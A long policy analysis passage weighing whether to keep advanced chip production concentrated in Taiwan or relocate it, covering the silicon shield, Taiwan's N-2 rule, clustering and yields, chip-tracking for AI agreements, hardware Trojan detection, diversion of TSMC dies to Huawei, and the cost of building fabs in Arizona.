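Fabs that are far apart still share some risks. A fab in Arizona and a fab in Germany both need ASML's machines to print the finest layers, and both depend on a few places, including Taiwan, for chemicals, spare parts and engineers. Bloomberg's economists assume that a war would reduce chip production outside Taiwan, partly because plants elsewhere would run out of Taiwanese materials.

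## The case for keeping production concentrated in Taiwan

Many people in Taiwan think the island's hold on chipmaking helps to prevent a war. In their view, moving plants abroad as insurance against a war would make one more likely, whereas buying insurance doesn't usually change the odds of the disaster.

Even a small rise in the risk of war could cancel the benefit of relocation. Suppose the yearly chance of war is 1 percent and relocation would cut the losses from a war by a fifth. The expected loss would still go up if relocation raised that chance above 1.25 percent. Nobody can estimate the odds of a war to within a quarter of a percentage point, so the dispute is mainly over what leaders in Beijing and Washington care about.

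Two other arguments for concentration do not depend on the risk of war. Plants that are close together may get new chips into production sooner, and governments may find a few plants easier to monitor than many.

### The silicon shield

The journalist Craig Addison popularised the term "silicon shield" around 2000. According to Domino Theory's *Is the Silicon Shield Real*, the idea is that China would not invade Taiwan because an invasion would put its own chip supply at risk, and that the United States and others might intervene to secure theirs. China gets about a third of its semiconductors from Taiwan, according to Asia Times. Addison concluded that moving production away would make Taiwan less safe. The Diplomat's *Silicon Shield 2.0* (2024) puts more weight on the damage to the world economy than on China's own purchases.

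Critics answer that Beijing wanted Taiwan long before anyone made chips there. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* argues that Beijing would want Taiwan just as much if it were poor and agrarian. Another of the think tank's essays, *Will China's Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War*, grants that chips give China more to lose by using force, but predicts that it would attack almost regardless of the consequences if Taiwan formally declared independence.

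McKinney (2024) gives the best reply in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence*. He agrees that China's claim to Taiwan is older than the chip industry, but thinks this objection misses how deterrence works. In his view, China has not invaded in 75 years because its losses would have outweighed its gains, and chips have been part of that calculation for the past 25 years.

An inequality shows where McKinney and the critics disagree. Let V be the value China's leaders place on taking Taiwan, K the harm they expect from a war apart from the loss of chips, and C the extra harm from losing the chips. They attack if V is greater than K + C. Chips therefore change the decision only when V lies between K and K + C. McKinney is right that C belongs in the sum. The critics could still be right that V is rarely in that range, because a declaration of independence would push it far above K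 + C and in quieter times it is below K.

We can't tell which from history, because China also held back for the fifty years before chips mattered. Its largest shows of force near Taiwan followed political events. It fired missiles into nearby waters in 1995 and 1996, after Taiwan's president visited the United States and before the island's election. It held large exercises in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited Taipei. Beijing's deliberations are secret, but no public evidence shows that it ever gave up a plan to use force because of chips.

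Taiwan's chips do seem to affect China's decisions short of war. During the 2022 crisis, China stopped importing Taiwanese citrus fruit and some fish, and stopped selling natural sand to Taiwan, but kept buying Taiwan's chips. This suggests that Beijing protects its chip supply when it chooses how to punish Taiwan, but it is weak evidence about whether chips would affect a decision to go to war.

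### Export controls and the shield

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) argue in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* that China has less to lose from a halt in Taiwan's production because US export controls have cut it off from the best accelerators made there. American AI companies have come to depend on those chips. If Chinese leaders decided that the United States was about to gain a decisive lead in AI, an attack on Taiwan could slow the Americans down.

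This weakens the shield but does not remove it. Most of the chips China buys from Taiwan are not advanced accelerators, and they go into products such as phones and computers that Chinese factories export. The Trump administration has also relaxed some controls. China would still face the wider damage from a war, which Bloomberg Economics estimated at 11 percent of China's output.

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick expect politics to matter most in Beijing. They list several reasons for Chinese caution, including a fragile economy, corruption in the armed forces and the possibility that Beijing doesn't believe the predictions about AI.

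Their argument implies that relocation could encourage China to act against Taiwan sooner. They think the United States is unlikely to gain any meaningful independence from Taiwan's chip industry before 2030. After that, cutting off Taiwan would do less harm to American AI, so if China wanted to do that harm, it would have a reason to act early. Finished plants in Arizona would reduce this incentive, but half-finished ones with a public timetable might increase it. Supporters of relocation can reply that the danger exists only because production is so concentrated now, and that waiting would prolong it. Both points seem partly right, and together they favour moving production quickly or not moving much of it.

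### Would America still help?

Taiwanese officials worry more about the second part of the shield, American resolve to defend the island. TSMC long resisted pressure to move its newest technology to the United States, and GZERO Media's *Will a silicon shield help protect Taiwan* attributes this partly to fears in Taipei that the move would weaken that resolve.

Some Americans would welcome a weaker tie to Taiwan. Defense Priorities' *Semiconductors are not a reason to defend Taiwan* (2024) rejects chips as grounds for defending the island. Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, warns that dependence on Taiwan's chips could become a trap for the United States. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* argues instead that Washington should use this dependence to make the business case for stability,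 at home and in Beijing.

The United States had reasons to protect Taiwan before it needed the island's chips. In March 1996, President Bill Clinton sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area during China's missile tests. At the time, American, Japanese and Korean companies dominated advanced chipmaking. The chips are also a better reason to prevent a war than to join one, because an American victory would not restart fabs that the fighting had stopped.

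The United States might even be more willing to fight if it had its own supply of chips, since it could better sustain a long war. Lutnick makes roughly this argument. On balance, relocation probably lowers American willingness to fight somewhat, but the 1996 crisis suggests that most of that willingness has other sources.

### Taiwan's answer to Washington

Taiwan's foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in November 2026 that America can't achieve technological dominance alone and that Taiwan is an "indispensable" partner, according to China Money Network's *Taiwan Casts Itself as Essential U.S. Tech Partner in China AI Race* (2026).

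Taiwan's government has been blunter about requests to move a fixed share of production. It rejected Lutnick's proposal of a 50-50 split in September 2025. In January 2026, the two governments agreed on lower tariffs and more Taiwanese investment. That same month, Lutnick said he wanted 40 percent of Taiwan's entire chip supply chain in the United States and threatened tariffs of 100 percent. Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun, who led Taiwan's tariff negotiations, said in February that she had told Washington this was "impossible" (Cyprus Mail, *Taiwan tells US it is 'impossible' to move 40 per cent*, 2026). She ruled out relocating Taiwan's science parks but offered to help the United States build its own cluster.

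Lutnick has also described his goal as a 40 percent American share of leading-edge manufacturing by the end of Trump's term. At the Phoenix groundbreaking in December, he instead gave figures for the cutting-edge chips that Americans use, saying that American plants made less than 2 percent of them when Trump took office and that the share was heading for 40 percent and then 50 (China Money Network's *Trump Puts Lutnick onstage as China Chip Controversy Shadows TSMC Groundbreaking* (2026)).

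Moving 40 percent of Taiwan's capacity to America is very different from building new capacity there until America has 40 percent of the total. If Taiwan has 100 units of capacity today and we count only these two countries, moving 40 percent would leave 60 units in Taiwan and put 40 in America. If Taiwan keeps its 100, America needs about 67 to reach a 40 percent share. If Taiwan grows to 150, America needs 100, as much as Taiwan has today. Cheng insists that Taiwan's capacity will keep growing, so her position allows a 40 percent American share in principle but makes it very expensive.

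TSMC's plans fall well short of it. The company runs 19 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan and intends to build 13 more there over the next several years, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026). It plans 12 facilities in the United States, which would be about 27 percent of the combined total. Sites differ in size, so this share is only a rough guide. Economy minister Kung Ming-hsin thinks the United States is unlikely to match TSMC's capacity in Taiwan (Focus Taiwan's *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity* (2026)).

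Taiwan's government has some control over the pace of TSMC's expansion in the United States, because TSMC needs its approval to put capital into its American subsidiary. TechNews' *經部核准台積電增資美子公司 200 億美元建晶圓廠* (2026) reports that the economy ministry approved another $20 billion in July. This sixth approval brought the approved total to $44 billion, about a sixth of the $265 billion TSMC has pledged.

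### How far behind overseas fabs must stay

The government also wants overseas fabs to use older technology than those at home. For years it required a gap of at least one generation, a policy known as N-1. In early 2025 J.W. Kuo, then economy minister, dismissed such limits as "old rules" and said companies should make their own decisions, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Taiwanese government lifts foreign chip making restrictions*.

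That openness ended later in 2025, when legislators passed a law that lets the authorities attach conditions to investments abroad. Premier Cho Jung-tai confirmed that the law was essentially about TSMC, and its stated aim was to return to N-1 (heise online's *TSMC not allowed to produce chips with cutting-edge tech in the US*). Officials then moved to N-2, a gap of two generations. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan considers TSMC export ban* warned that this could slow TSMC's American expansion.

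On December 8, 2026, Wu Cheng-wen, head of Taiwan's National Science and Technology Council, told the legislature that the government follows N-2 but has not put it into law. Cho called it an understanding between government and industry. An opposition legislator, Liu Shu-pin, objected that without a legal basis or penalties, companies could leave if Taiwan became unstable (報新聞's *N-2原則未明文化 吳誠文：明年下半年進1.4奈米* (2026)).

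Even compliance depends on how generations are counted. Wu's method, which SETN's *問台積電1事劉書彬脫口「數學還會算」 卓榮泰笑打臉：這不是數學* describes as the industry standard, multiplies the number in the node's name by 0.7 for each generation. Starting from 3 nanometres, this gives about 2.1 and then about 1.5, so by this count a 3-nanometre fab is two generations behind a 1.4-nanometre one.

TSMC already makes 2-nanometre chips in Taiwan and plans to start 3-nanometre production in Arizona in 2027. Wu says that Taiwan will begin 1.4-nanometre production in the second half of that year, which would keep it two generations ahead. But TSMC said in 2025 that it planned to start 1.4-nanometre production in 2028. Unless it has brought that date forward, Arizona could be only one generation behind Taiwan for the first months of its 3-nanometre production.

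Taiwan's N-2 rule, which keeps overseas fabs at least two generations behind its best, restricts accelerators less than it might seem to, because their designers often don't use the newest node. Nvidia's Rubin, for example, uses a 3-nanometre process. A fab two generations behind Taiwan's best may be only one generation behind the process used for the chips that AI companies want.

### Why a cluster might be faster

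Taiwan is less than 400 kilometres long, so TSMC's researchers, its most advanced fabs, most of its packaging lines and many of its suppliers are within a few hours' travel of one another. *Chip competition is getting fierce* (Liao, 2026) argues that this is what competitors find hardest to copy, because TSMC combines customers' demands, process control, equipment, packaging and high yields in one system. *Why Taiwan Holds the Key to the U.S.–China AI Superpower Race* (Lin, 2026) makes a similar case.

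Distance matters most when a process is new and many dies fail. Engineers run a batch of wafers, test the dies and trace the faults to a machine, a chemical or a feature of the design. Then they change something and run another batch. Proximity can't shorten the wafers' time in the fab, but the next batch can start sooner if the people who find and fix the faults work near each other. A toolmaker's specialist may have to inspect a machine, for example, or a packaging team may find a problem that only the fab can fix.

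A standard yield formula shows what a faster round is worth. If defects fall randomly, the share of good dies is

Y = e^(−AD)

where A is the area of the die and D is the number of defects per unit of area. Take a large die of 8 square centimetres and a new process with 0.2 defects per square centimetre, so that 20 percent of dies work. Assume that each round of fixes removes a fifth of the remaining defects. A cluster that completes a round every 16 weeks gets through five in 80 weeks and reaches a yield of 59 percent. A scattered operation that needs 20 weeks gets through four and reaches 52 percent. The cluster gets about 14 percent more good dies from each wafer. These inputs are illustrative, and real engineers also learn from partial runs that take much less time.

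There are few good measurements of the effect of clustering. TSMC's first Arizona fab took about four and a half years from announcement to volume production, from May 2020 to late 2024. Its Kaohsiung fab was not much faster, taking about four years from the first announcement in November 2021. An industry source in SETN's *加碼對美投資！台積電擴建2奈米 產業人士曝「護國神山」5年計畫* said that Kaohsiung took only two years, but TSMC first planned that fab for older chips and switched the plan to 2 nanometres in 2023. Permits and the supply of construction workers also affect these dates, so the comparison is weak evidence about clustering.

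Yields are a better test, and early results favoured Arizona. Rick Cassidy, who led TSMC's American business, said in October 2024 that yields in trial production there were about 4 percentage points higher than at comparable plants in Taiwan. TSMC had already spent years perfecting the process in Taiwan, so this is compatible with the clustering argument. But it suggests that clustering helps mainly in developing a process, and that a distant fab can copy a mature one without losing much. Wu told legislators that the lead fab for every advanced process will stay in Taiwan. If so, TSMC can keep most of the benefit of the cluster while building abroad, and the N-2 policy may reduce its efficiency only slightly.

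The cluster is also running short of people. Taiwan produces about 5,000 master's and doctoral graduates a year in fields related to semiconductors, and Wu admits this is too few. Liu said that the number of science and engineering graduates had fallen by 32 percent in about two decades, to 91,500 a year. The shortage can be used to argue for keeping production in Taiwan, because sending scarce engineers to Arizona weakens the teams at home. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's overseas expansion faces talent management gap, says co-COO Y.J. Mii*, reports that TSMC also lacks managers for its overseas sites. But the shortage can also be used to argue for expanding abroad, since an industry that can't hire enough people in Taiwan will have to train them somewhere else. Cho told legislators that companies can't rely on Taiwan for all their overseas staff.

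Plants close together also share hazards. TSMC's expansion is turning Taibao, a town of about 40,000 people in Chiayi county, into one of the world's largest advanced packaging bases, according to *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* (Qin and Yang, 2026). In January 2025 a magnitude 6.4 earthquake struck the same county, and TSMC put its losses from that month's earthquakes at about NT$5.3 billion (roughly $160 million).

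### Fewer plants to watch

Export controls, and any future international agreement to limit AI development, require governments to know roughly how many accelerators exist and who has them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips in preference to searching for secret data centres. A country could hide a data centre or spread one training run over many small sites, but the chips come from a narrow supply chain that inspectors could monitor.

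Under this scheme, inspectors first establish where the chips are, through declarations and site visits or by monitoring the fabs. They then make sure the chips stay there, which they could do with existing technology by using cameras and repeated counts. A more advanced method would verify each chip's rough location by timing its replies to servers around the world, since replies from farther away take longer. Anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its replies, so the chips would need to resist tampering.

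Inspectors would do better to count finished packages and compare the total with deliveries of memory than to count only wafers, because a fab could hide working dies by understating its yield. Suppose a fab processes 10,000 wafers a month with 60 accelerator dies on each, or 600,000 dies. If it reports a yield 2 percentage points below the true figure, 12,000 working dies go unrecorded every month, enough for 6,000 packages with two dies each. Scher and Thiergart worry that sites with around 5,000 chips could be combined for a large training run, so this gap is serious. At eight memory stacks per package, as in Rubin, the missing packages would need 48,000 stacks, and another company would have a record of selling them.

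Dispersing production makes AI hardware harder to monitor and control, and some of the technology needed may come too late. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews 20 methods and finds that those a treaty would need most, such as a tamper-resistant meter on each chip, are the least mature. They would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely enough, so work that began now would be finished between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari warns that concentrated manufacturing will keep such controls practical for only about that long, and that this period is shrinking.

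The warning applies less to a TSMC fab in Arizona, which adds a site to inspect but keeps the same company and records and is under American law. It applies much more to new manufacturers, especially in a country that refused inspection. China's own chip industry is the obvious example, and keeping TSMC in Taiwan won't stop it from growing. The oversight argument therefore supports having few chipmakers, all in cooperative countries, more than having them in Taiwan.

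*Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (Chuang, 2026) reports that Taiwan is cooperating and plans to align its export controls with the American rule that covers foreign goods made with US technology. A treaty with China would be more awkward, because Beijing might object to any agreement that treated Taiwan as a separate party. But the International Atomic Energy Agency provides a precedent, since it inspects nuclear material in Taiwan even though Taiwan is not a member.

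Having few plants also doesn't guarantee that governments know where the chips go. In December 2026, US senators were questioning Nvidia's chief executive about how its advanced chips had reached China, even though one foundry had made nearly all of them for years.

### Where the two cases part

Both sides accept that losing Taiwan's plants now would be a disaster. They disagree about what new plants elsewhere would achieve, and evidence could help resolve part of that disagreement.

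Supporters of moving production tend to assume that a chip made at home is safer from tampering, theft and diversion, while opponents think this depends on the people who handle it. The two sides also expect very different costs. If a fab in Arizona is only slightly more expensive to run than one in Taiwan, the efficiency argument for Taiwan is much weaker.

They also disagree about what policy can change. Subsidies and tariffs may be moving factories, or governments may be paying for plants that companies would have built anyway. Another disagreement is over how many accelerators the rest of the world could make if supply from Taiwan were cut off, which determines whether relocation is worthwhile as insurance. Finally, they disagree about who ends up with compute, the computing power available for AI work. Taiwan makes most accelerators today and American companies buy most of them, yet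 supporters of relocation often speak as if a country that makes accelerators will also get to use them.

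## Whether the place of production protects chips from tampering, theft and diversion

Making chips domestically offers some protection against tampering but much less against diversion, because a secure fab can still sell to a customer who lies about their identity.

### What a dishonest plant could do

A fab could hide a change in a circuit, which engineers call a hardware Trojan, that might leak data or make the chip fail on command. Puschner, Moos and colleagues, in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, trace public discussion of the idea to the US Defense Department in 2005. A packaging plant could substitute a used or doctored part for the one the customer ordered, and a test house could let it through. Fabs also receive the complete layout of every chip they make, so a disloyal employee could copy a design. Anyone holding chips, finished or not, could pass them to a buyer who is legally barred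 from having them.

Theft and diversion happen regularly, but nobody has publicly documented a foundry putting a Trojan into a customer's accelerator. Governments still worry about it because one change could affect many chips. Ansari argues that even a state could not plausibly tamper with thousands of chips one by one, and that the more serious threat is a backdoor added during design, fabrication or packaging, which would then appear in a whole production run.

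Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* that one employee with access to the files could carry out such an attack without the help of the foundry's management, and so could an intruder who reached the files on their way to the fab. The intruder might be on another continent, and a fab in Arizona is not obviously harder to hack than one in Taiwan. China would probably find it harder to recruit an insider in Arizona, though nobody has measured by how much.

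Theft also happens in friendly countries. In August 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors charged three engineers over the theft of secrets about TSMC's 2-nanometre process. The year before, US prosecutors had charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer in California, with copying files on the company's accelerators and data centres. Ding worked for a company that designs chips, so the location of the fab made no difference.

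### What inspection can find

Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023) describes a test of tamper detection by researchers in Germany and Belgium. They had four real chips, made on the 90, 65, 40 and 28-nanometre nodes, and the design files for each. Because they couldn't plant Trojans in finished chips, one of them changed the design files instead. The others, who didn't know where the changes were, photographed the chips under an electron microscope and looked for mismatches between the images and the files.

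They found 37 of 40. All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip, where a speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells (the small standard circuits that designers combine into larger ones). The software also raised 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells.

Dorschel and colleagues reanalysed the same images with better software and detected every change. But they also found that the standard-cell library used for each of the four chips contained cells that do different jobs yet look the same, or nearly the same, under the microscope. The 28-nanometre library had five pairs that their method could not tell apart. In a simulation, swapping two or three such cells disabled a basic security check in a small processor.

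More expensive imaging might distinguish these cells, and electrical tests might catch some of the swaps. Designers can also avoid the look-alike cells, which makes the chip only slightly larger or slower. This protects the chip equally well wherever it is made.

Accelerators are far larger than any of the four chips. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors. If half of them sit in standard cells of ten transistors each, the chip has 4 billion cells, and at the 2023 rate of false alarms, analysts would have to check about 1.3 million by hand. Better software would lower that number, though the H100's features are also much smaller than those on the four chips.

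Electron microscopy on this scale destroys the chip, so inspectors have to examine a few and trust the rest. This works better than it sounds against a change made in the fab. The fab prints the same pattern on every die, so a single sample should contain the Trojan. Sampling works badly against a packaging plant that doctors only some units. If a share p of the chips is bad, a sample of n chips includes at least one bad one with probability

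1 − (1 − p)^n

If one chip in 1,000 is bad, inspectors would have to destroy about 3,000 chips to have a 95 percent chance of including a bad one. A substituted part should be easier to spot than a swapped cell.

X-rays can image the inside of a chip without destroying it, but only over tiny areas at the resolution needed. *LamNI* (Holler, Odstrčil and colleagues, 2020) describes a Swiss instrument that gets its X-rays from a synchrotron, a research machine the size of a large building. The instrument resolved details of about 19 nanometres in a chip made on a 16-nanometre process, over a patch roughly 0.05 millimetres across. Covering the largest die that current machines can print would take about 350,000 such patches.

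In *Nanoscale Three-Dimensional Imaging of Integrated Circuits Using a Scanning Electron Microscope*, Nakamura, Szypryt and colleagues (2024) built a machine that fits in an ordinary laboratory and could image 160-nanometre features in a 130-nanometre chip, a generation that dates from about 2001. According to *A tabletop X-ray tomography instrument for nanometer-scale imaging*, the number of X-ray photons required rises with the inverse fourth power of the resolution, while the output of the X-ray source falls at least with the square of its size. Details ten times finer therefore require 10,000 times as many photons from a source that emits at most a hundredth as many per second, so the scan takes at least a million times as long. A more recent study, *Nano-laminography with a transmission X-ray microscope*, still used a chip only 2 millimetres square.

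| Study | Chip | What the test covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ruhr University Bochum | Four chips, 90 to 28 nm | 1.5 million cells; 37 of 40 changes found |
| Holler and colleagues | 16 nm | A patch about 0.05 mm across |
| Nakamura and colleagues | 130 nm | Features of 160 nm in six layers |
| *Nano-laminography with a transmission X-ray microscope* | 2 × 2 mm | A selected region |
| For comparison: a large accelerator die | 5 or 3 nm, up to 33 × 26 mm | None of these studies |

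Electrical screening, which is quicker, compares a chip's power use or other signals with those of a chip known to be sound. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (January 2026) warns that such methods are worse than imaging at locating an alteration. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) put the smallest detectable Trojan at between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of the original design. Methods have improved since, but even a ten-thousandth of an H100 is 8 million transistors. Ansari describes a proposed security circuit that needs fewer than 40,000. If a fab altered the entire run, inspectors might also have no sound chip for comparison.

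Government laboratories may have better tools that they don't publish. There is a "glaring lack of public case studies", according to an abstract posted by IACR (2022), an association of cryptographers, and four years later that still seems true. Buyers of accelerators can't tell from the public evidence how much inspection would catch.

### The Pentagon's answers

The US Defense Department began by choosing plants it could trust. In 2004 it set up the Trusted Foundry programme with the National Security Agency, starting with a contract for IBM's fabs. The Defense Microelectronics Activity, a Pentagon office, accredits suppliers for particular steps, from design to packaging and test. A supplier needs security clearances for its site and for staff who handle sensitive work. It must also limit foreign ownership and influence, keep a documented chain of custody, and guard against tampering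 and reverse engineering. A US location makes the clearances much easier to get, but most of the requirements concern people, ownership and records.

Accreditation did not keep suppliers at the leading edge. In 2015 IBM transferred its fabs to GlobalFoundries, which was owned by an Abu Dhabi state fund. Three years later GlobalFoundries stopped developing 7-nanometre chips, so weapons designers had to choose between an accredited foundry and the newest process.

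By 2020 Pentagon officials were therefore talking about "zero trust", an idea from computer security. The department would assume that no plant was safe and would instead collect evidence about each chip from its design files, production records and tests of the finished part. In principle this lets the department buy from any commercial fab, but it needs reliable ways to detect tampering, and there is little public evidence that these exist for advanced chips.

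Congress later funded a trusted site as well, through the $3.5 billion Secure Enclave programme, which the Defense Department oversees. In August 2025 Intel said its award was $3.2 billion. GAO left the programme out of its 2026 audit of semiconductor incentives, and there is little public information about what the money has produced.

Military orders alone could not sustain such a fab, since the armed forces buy only 1 or 2 percent of chips by the usual estimates. If a $20 billion fab can process 300,000 wafers a year and its cost is spread over five years, construction and equipment add about $13,000 to the cost of each wafer at full output. At 6,000 wafers a year, or 2 percent of capacity, they would add about $670,000.

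Advocates reply that the military can share a fab with commercial customers, who pay for most of it. Intel suits this plan because it is an American company that already makes advanced chips in the United States. But the arrangement lasts only as long as Intel wants to run fabs, and the government has tried to keep it in the business. According to the Congressional Research Service, the August 2025 deal gave the government a 9.9 percent stake in Intel in exchange for the company's federal awards. The government can take another 5 percent if Intel's share of its foundry business falls below 51 percent. Intel's finance chief said that the deal should deter a sale. The deal also released Intel from the construction milestones in its main CHIPS Act award, but the separate conditions on its Secure Enclave money remained.

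Sharing a fab is a reasonable answer to the volume problem, but it does not protect the accelerators in ordinary data centres. Most of those accelerators contain dies made by TSMC.

### The TSMC dies that reached Huawei

The Chinese company Huawei has been unable to buy from TSMC legally since 2020, because US rules cover foreign chips made with American technology. In 2023 and 2024 it nevertheless obtained millions of TSMC logic dies for its Ascend accelerators through the chip designer Sophgo, according to *Moolenaar* (2026). This account comes from John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, who wants tighter controls and calls Sophgo a front company. Sophgo has denied doing business with Huawei.

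On that account, TSMC made sound dies to the design it had received but failed to identify the customer. It shipped the dies unpackaged, which made their purpose harder to judge. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains why. The bureau, which runs US export controls, had told foundries to be suspicious of products with memory stacks and more than 50 billion transistors, but a customer could order a die with just under that many transistors and have another company build it into a more powerful package. Contracts might also prevent a foundry from studying the design files.

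The January 2025 rule reverses the burden of proof. When a foundry or a packaging contractor exports an advanced logic die, the rule presumes that the die is a restricted accelerator and needs a licence, whatever the customer says. There are three ways to overcome the presumption:

- The designer is on an approved list, which began with 33 companies including Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet and Amazon, or qualifies as an "authorized" designer by meeting conditions on its headquarters and ownership and agreeing to supply information.
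- The foundry packages the die itself, outside Macau, China and the other countries under US arms embargoes, and attests that the finished package is below a size limit.
- An approved packaging company does the work and makes the same attestation. The first list had 24 names, among them TSMC, ASE, Amkor and Intel.

The basic limit is 30 billion transistors, counting every die in the package. ArentFox Schiff, a law firm, notes that the limit for packages without high-bandwidth memory is higher, at 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. An accelerator like the H100 has far more transistors than any of these limits allow, so it needs either an approved or authorised designer or a licence. The packaging routes are for phone processors and other chips to which the presumption would otherwise apply.

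Packaging is the first point at which someone can count what is in the finished product. A die that stays with TSMC or an approved contractor until then is much harder to pass off as something else. The rule requires that packaging happen outside embargoed countries and that an approved company do it, so it treats a packaging line in Taiwan the same as one in Arizona. Companies with a Chinese parent cannot be approved, even if their plants are elsewhere. The first list of approved companies left out KYEC, the Taiwanese firm that reportedly tests most of Nvidia's accelerators, but this makes little difference because Nvidia is an approved designer.

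It is unclear whether the rule still applies. In May 2025 the bureau said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a related rule containing the worldwide licence requirement on which the presumption relies. In August 2026 Moolenaar warned that some companies might read this as permission to export unpackaged dies without the checks, although many already seemed to assume that the checks still applied. An April notice from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) supports that assumption. It extended the deadline for designers to apply for approved status to December 31, 2026, which would have had little point if the rule no longer applied. After that date, a designer that hasn't yet been approved can keep its authorised status for only 180 days after applying.

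### American tests for chips bound for China

A year after the foundry rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security opened a legal route to China for some older accelerators, and this time it required work in the United States. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since January 15, covers Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and chips of similar or lower performance. Officials used to presume they would refuse a licence, but they now judge each application on its merits if the exporter meets a list of conditions.

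One condition is that an independent laboratory reviews every shipment in the United States before it leaves. The laboratory must have its headquarters there and no financial stake in the sale. It can test a representative sample, which it chooses itself, to check that processing performance, memory bandwidth and other specifications are no higher than the application states. Sales to China are also limited to half the processing power that the exporter has shipped to American customers. The buyer must screen remote users.

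The more favourable policy applies only to exports from the United States, so chips made and packaged in Taiwan must be shipped there before going to China, which also exposes them to the Section 232 tariff. A laboratory in Taipei could measure the same specifications, but testing in the United States puts the laboratory under American law, and the bureau can withdraw the laboratory's qualification at any time.

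The tests do not check for Trojans, which the buyer is more likely to worry about than the seller. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged backdoors in another accelerator, the H20, and Nvidia denied there were any. Chinese officials could see a stop at an American laboratory as another opportunity for tampering.

Laboratory testing cannot show who will use the chips, so it cannot make up for weak checks on customers. Times of AI's *NYT* (2026) reports that a New York Times investigation from November found that the Commerce Department had cleared a Beijing firm called New Matrix to assemble H200 servers. The firm had an empty office and ties to Wise Road, a company on a US blacklist. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the department's export-control bureau,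 had pressed staff to speed up approvals.

The volumes have been small so far. Kessler told Congress in July that very few H200s had reached China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent followed in August. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that US licenses allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

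### What location adds

If two TSMC fabs had the same managers, procedures and customers, but one was in Taiwan and the other in Arizona, the Arizona fab would be under more direct American legal authority. Investigators could search it, courts could demand its records and prosecutors could charge its staff. US export rules apply to the Taiwanese fab too, but enforcing them there requires cooperation from TSMC and the Taiwanese government. The Arizona fab could also hire staff with security clearances more easily, which matters a lot for chips used in weapons but rather little for those used in commercial data centres.

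Those benefits weaken once a chip leaves the site. If a die made in Arizona goes to Taiwan for packaging, workers there could still substitute a part. A first advanced packaging line in America may therefore improve custody more than another fab would.

The place of production protects chips less against diversion than against tampering or theft. Sophgo's order would probably have looked just as ordinary at a plant in Phoenix, and finished accelerators can be diverted long after they leave any factory. Checks on ownership and customers address diversion more directly, and governments can require them of plants in any friendly country.

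A blind trial of chip inspection could settle much of the argument about tampering. Researchers would need accelerator-sized dies made on a 5 or 3-nanometre node, with known differences from their design files, and inspectors who did not know where to look. If the inspectors found nearly all the differences, the Pentagon could buy from any fab that gave it samples and files, and a domestic site would add little protection against tampering. If they missed many, buyers would have to rely on controlling staff and access, and a domestic site helps most with that.

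The bureau could publish where chips left the legal supply chain in each diversion case it has investigated, whether at the fab, the packaging plant, a reseller or a licensed customer. If most cases began with a customer acting as a front for another buyer, as Huawei's apparently did, moving factories would do little to prevent more of them.

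## What it costs a firm to move production

A government can treat a fab in Arizona as insurance, but the company that builds it, usually TSMC in the case of accelerators, has to earn its money back by selling chips. It has to estimate what the plant will cost to build and run, how long it will take to reach volume production, what share of its dies will work, and whether customers will still want the output several years after it commits the money.

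Most of the public argument has been about running costs. Estimates of how much more it costs to make chips in the United States than in Taiwan range from under 10 percent to 50 percent, and much of the disagreement comes from counting different things.

### What the cost estimates count

The lowest estimate comes from TechInsights, a firm that analyses chips and their production costs. It calculated that TSMC pays less than 10 percent more to process a given wafer in Arizona than in Taiwan, according to TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Arizona* (2025), a collection of trade news. Equipment accounts for well over two-thirds of a wafer's cost, and toolmakers such as ASML charge similar prices everywhere. Labour accounts for less than 2 percent, so even tripling wages would add less than 4 percent to the total.

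TechInsights attributed most of the gap to the expense of starting up at a new site with a new workforce, an expense that should shrink with time. Its estimate covers wafer processing but not the money TSMC lost to delays. TechInsights also had to model the costs from outside the company, since TSMC does not publish the cost of a wafer at each plant.

Other estimates are much higher. A report from before mass production began, also carried by TechPowerUp, put Arizona's costs about 30 percent above Taiwan's and attributed the difference to the price of importing materials. Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, said in 2022 that, based on the company's experience with an older American plant, making chips in the United States cost about 50 percent more.

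Wendell Huang, TSMC's finance chief, told investors in January 2023 that the buildings for an American fab could cost four or five times as much as in Taiwan. The cost per wafer could still differ by less than 10 percent. For example, if a fab needed $9 billion of tools in either place, and its buildings cost $1 billion in Taiwan and $4 billion in Arizona, the Arizona fab would cost 30 percent more to build. But if the company spread the cost of the tools over five years and the buildings over 20, the yearly charge would be $1.85 billion in Taiwan and $2 billion in Arizona, a difference of 8 percent.

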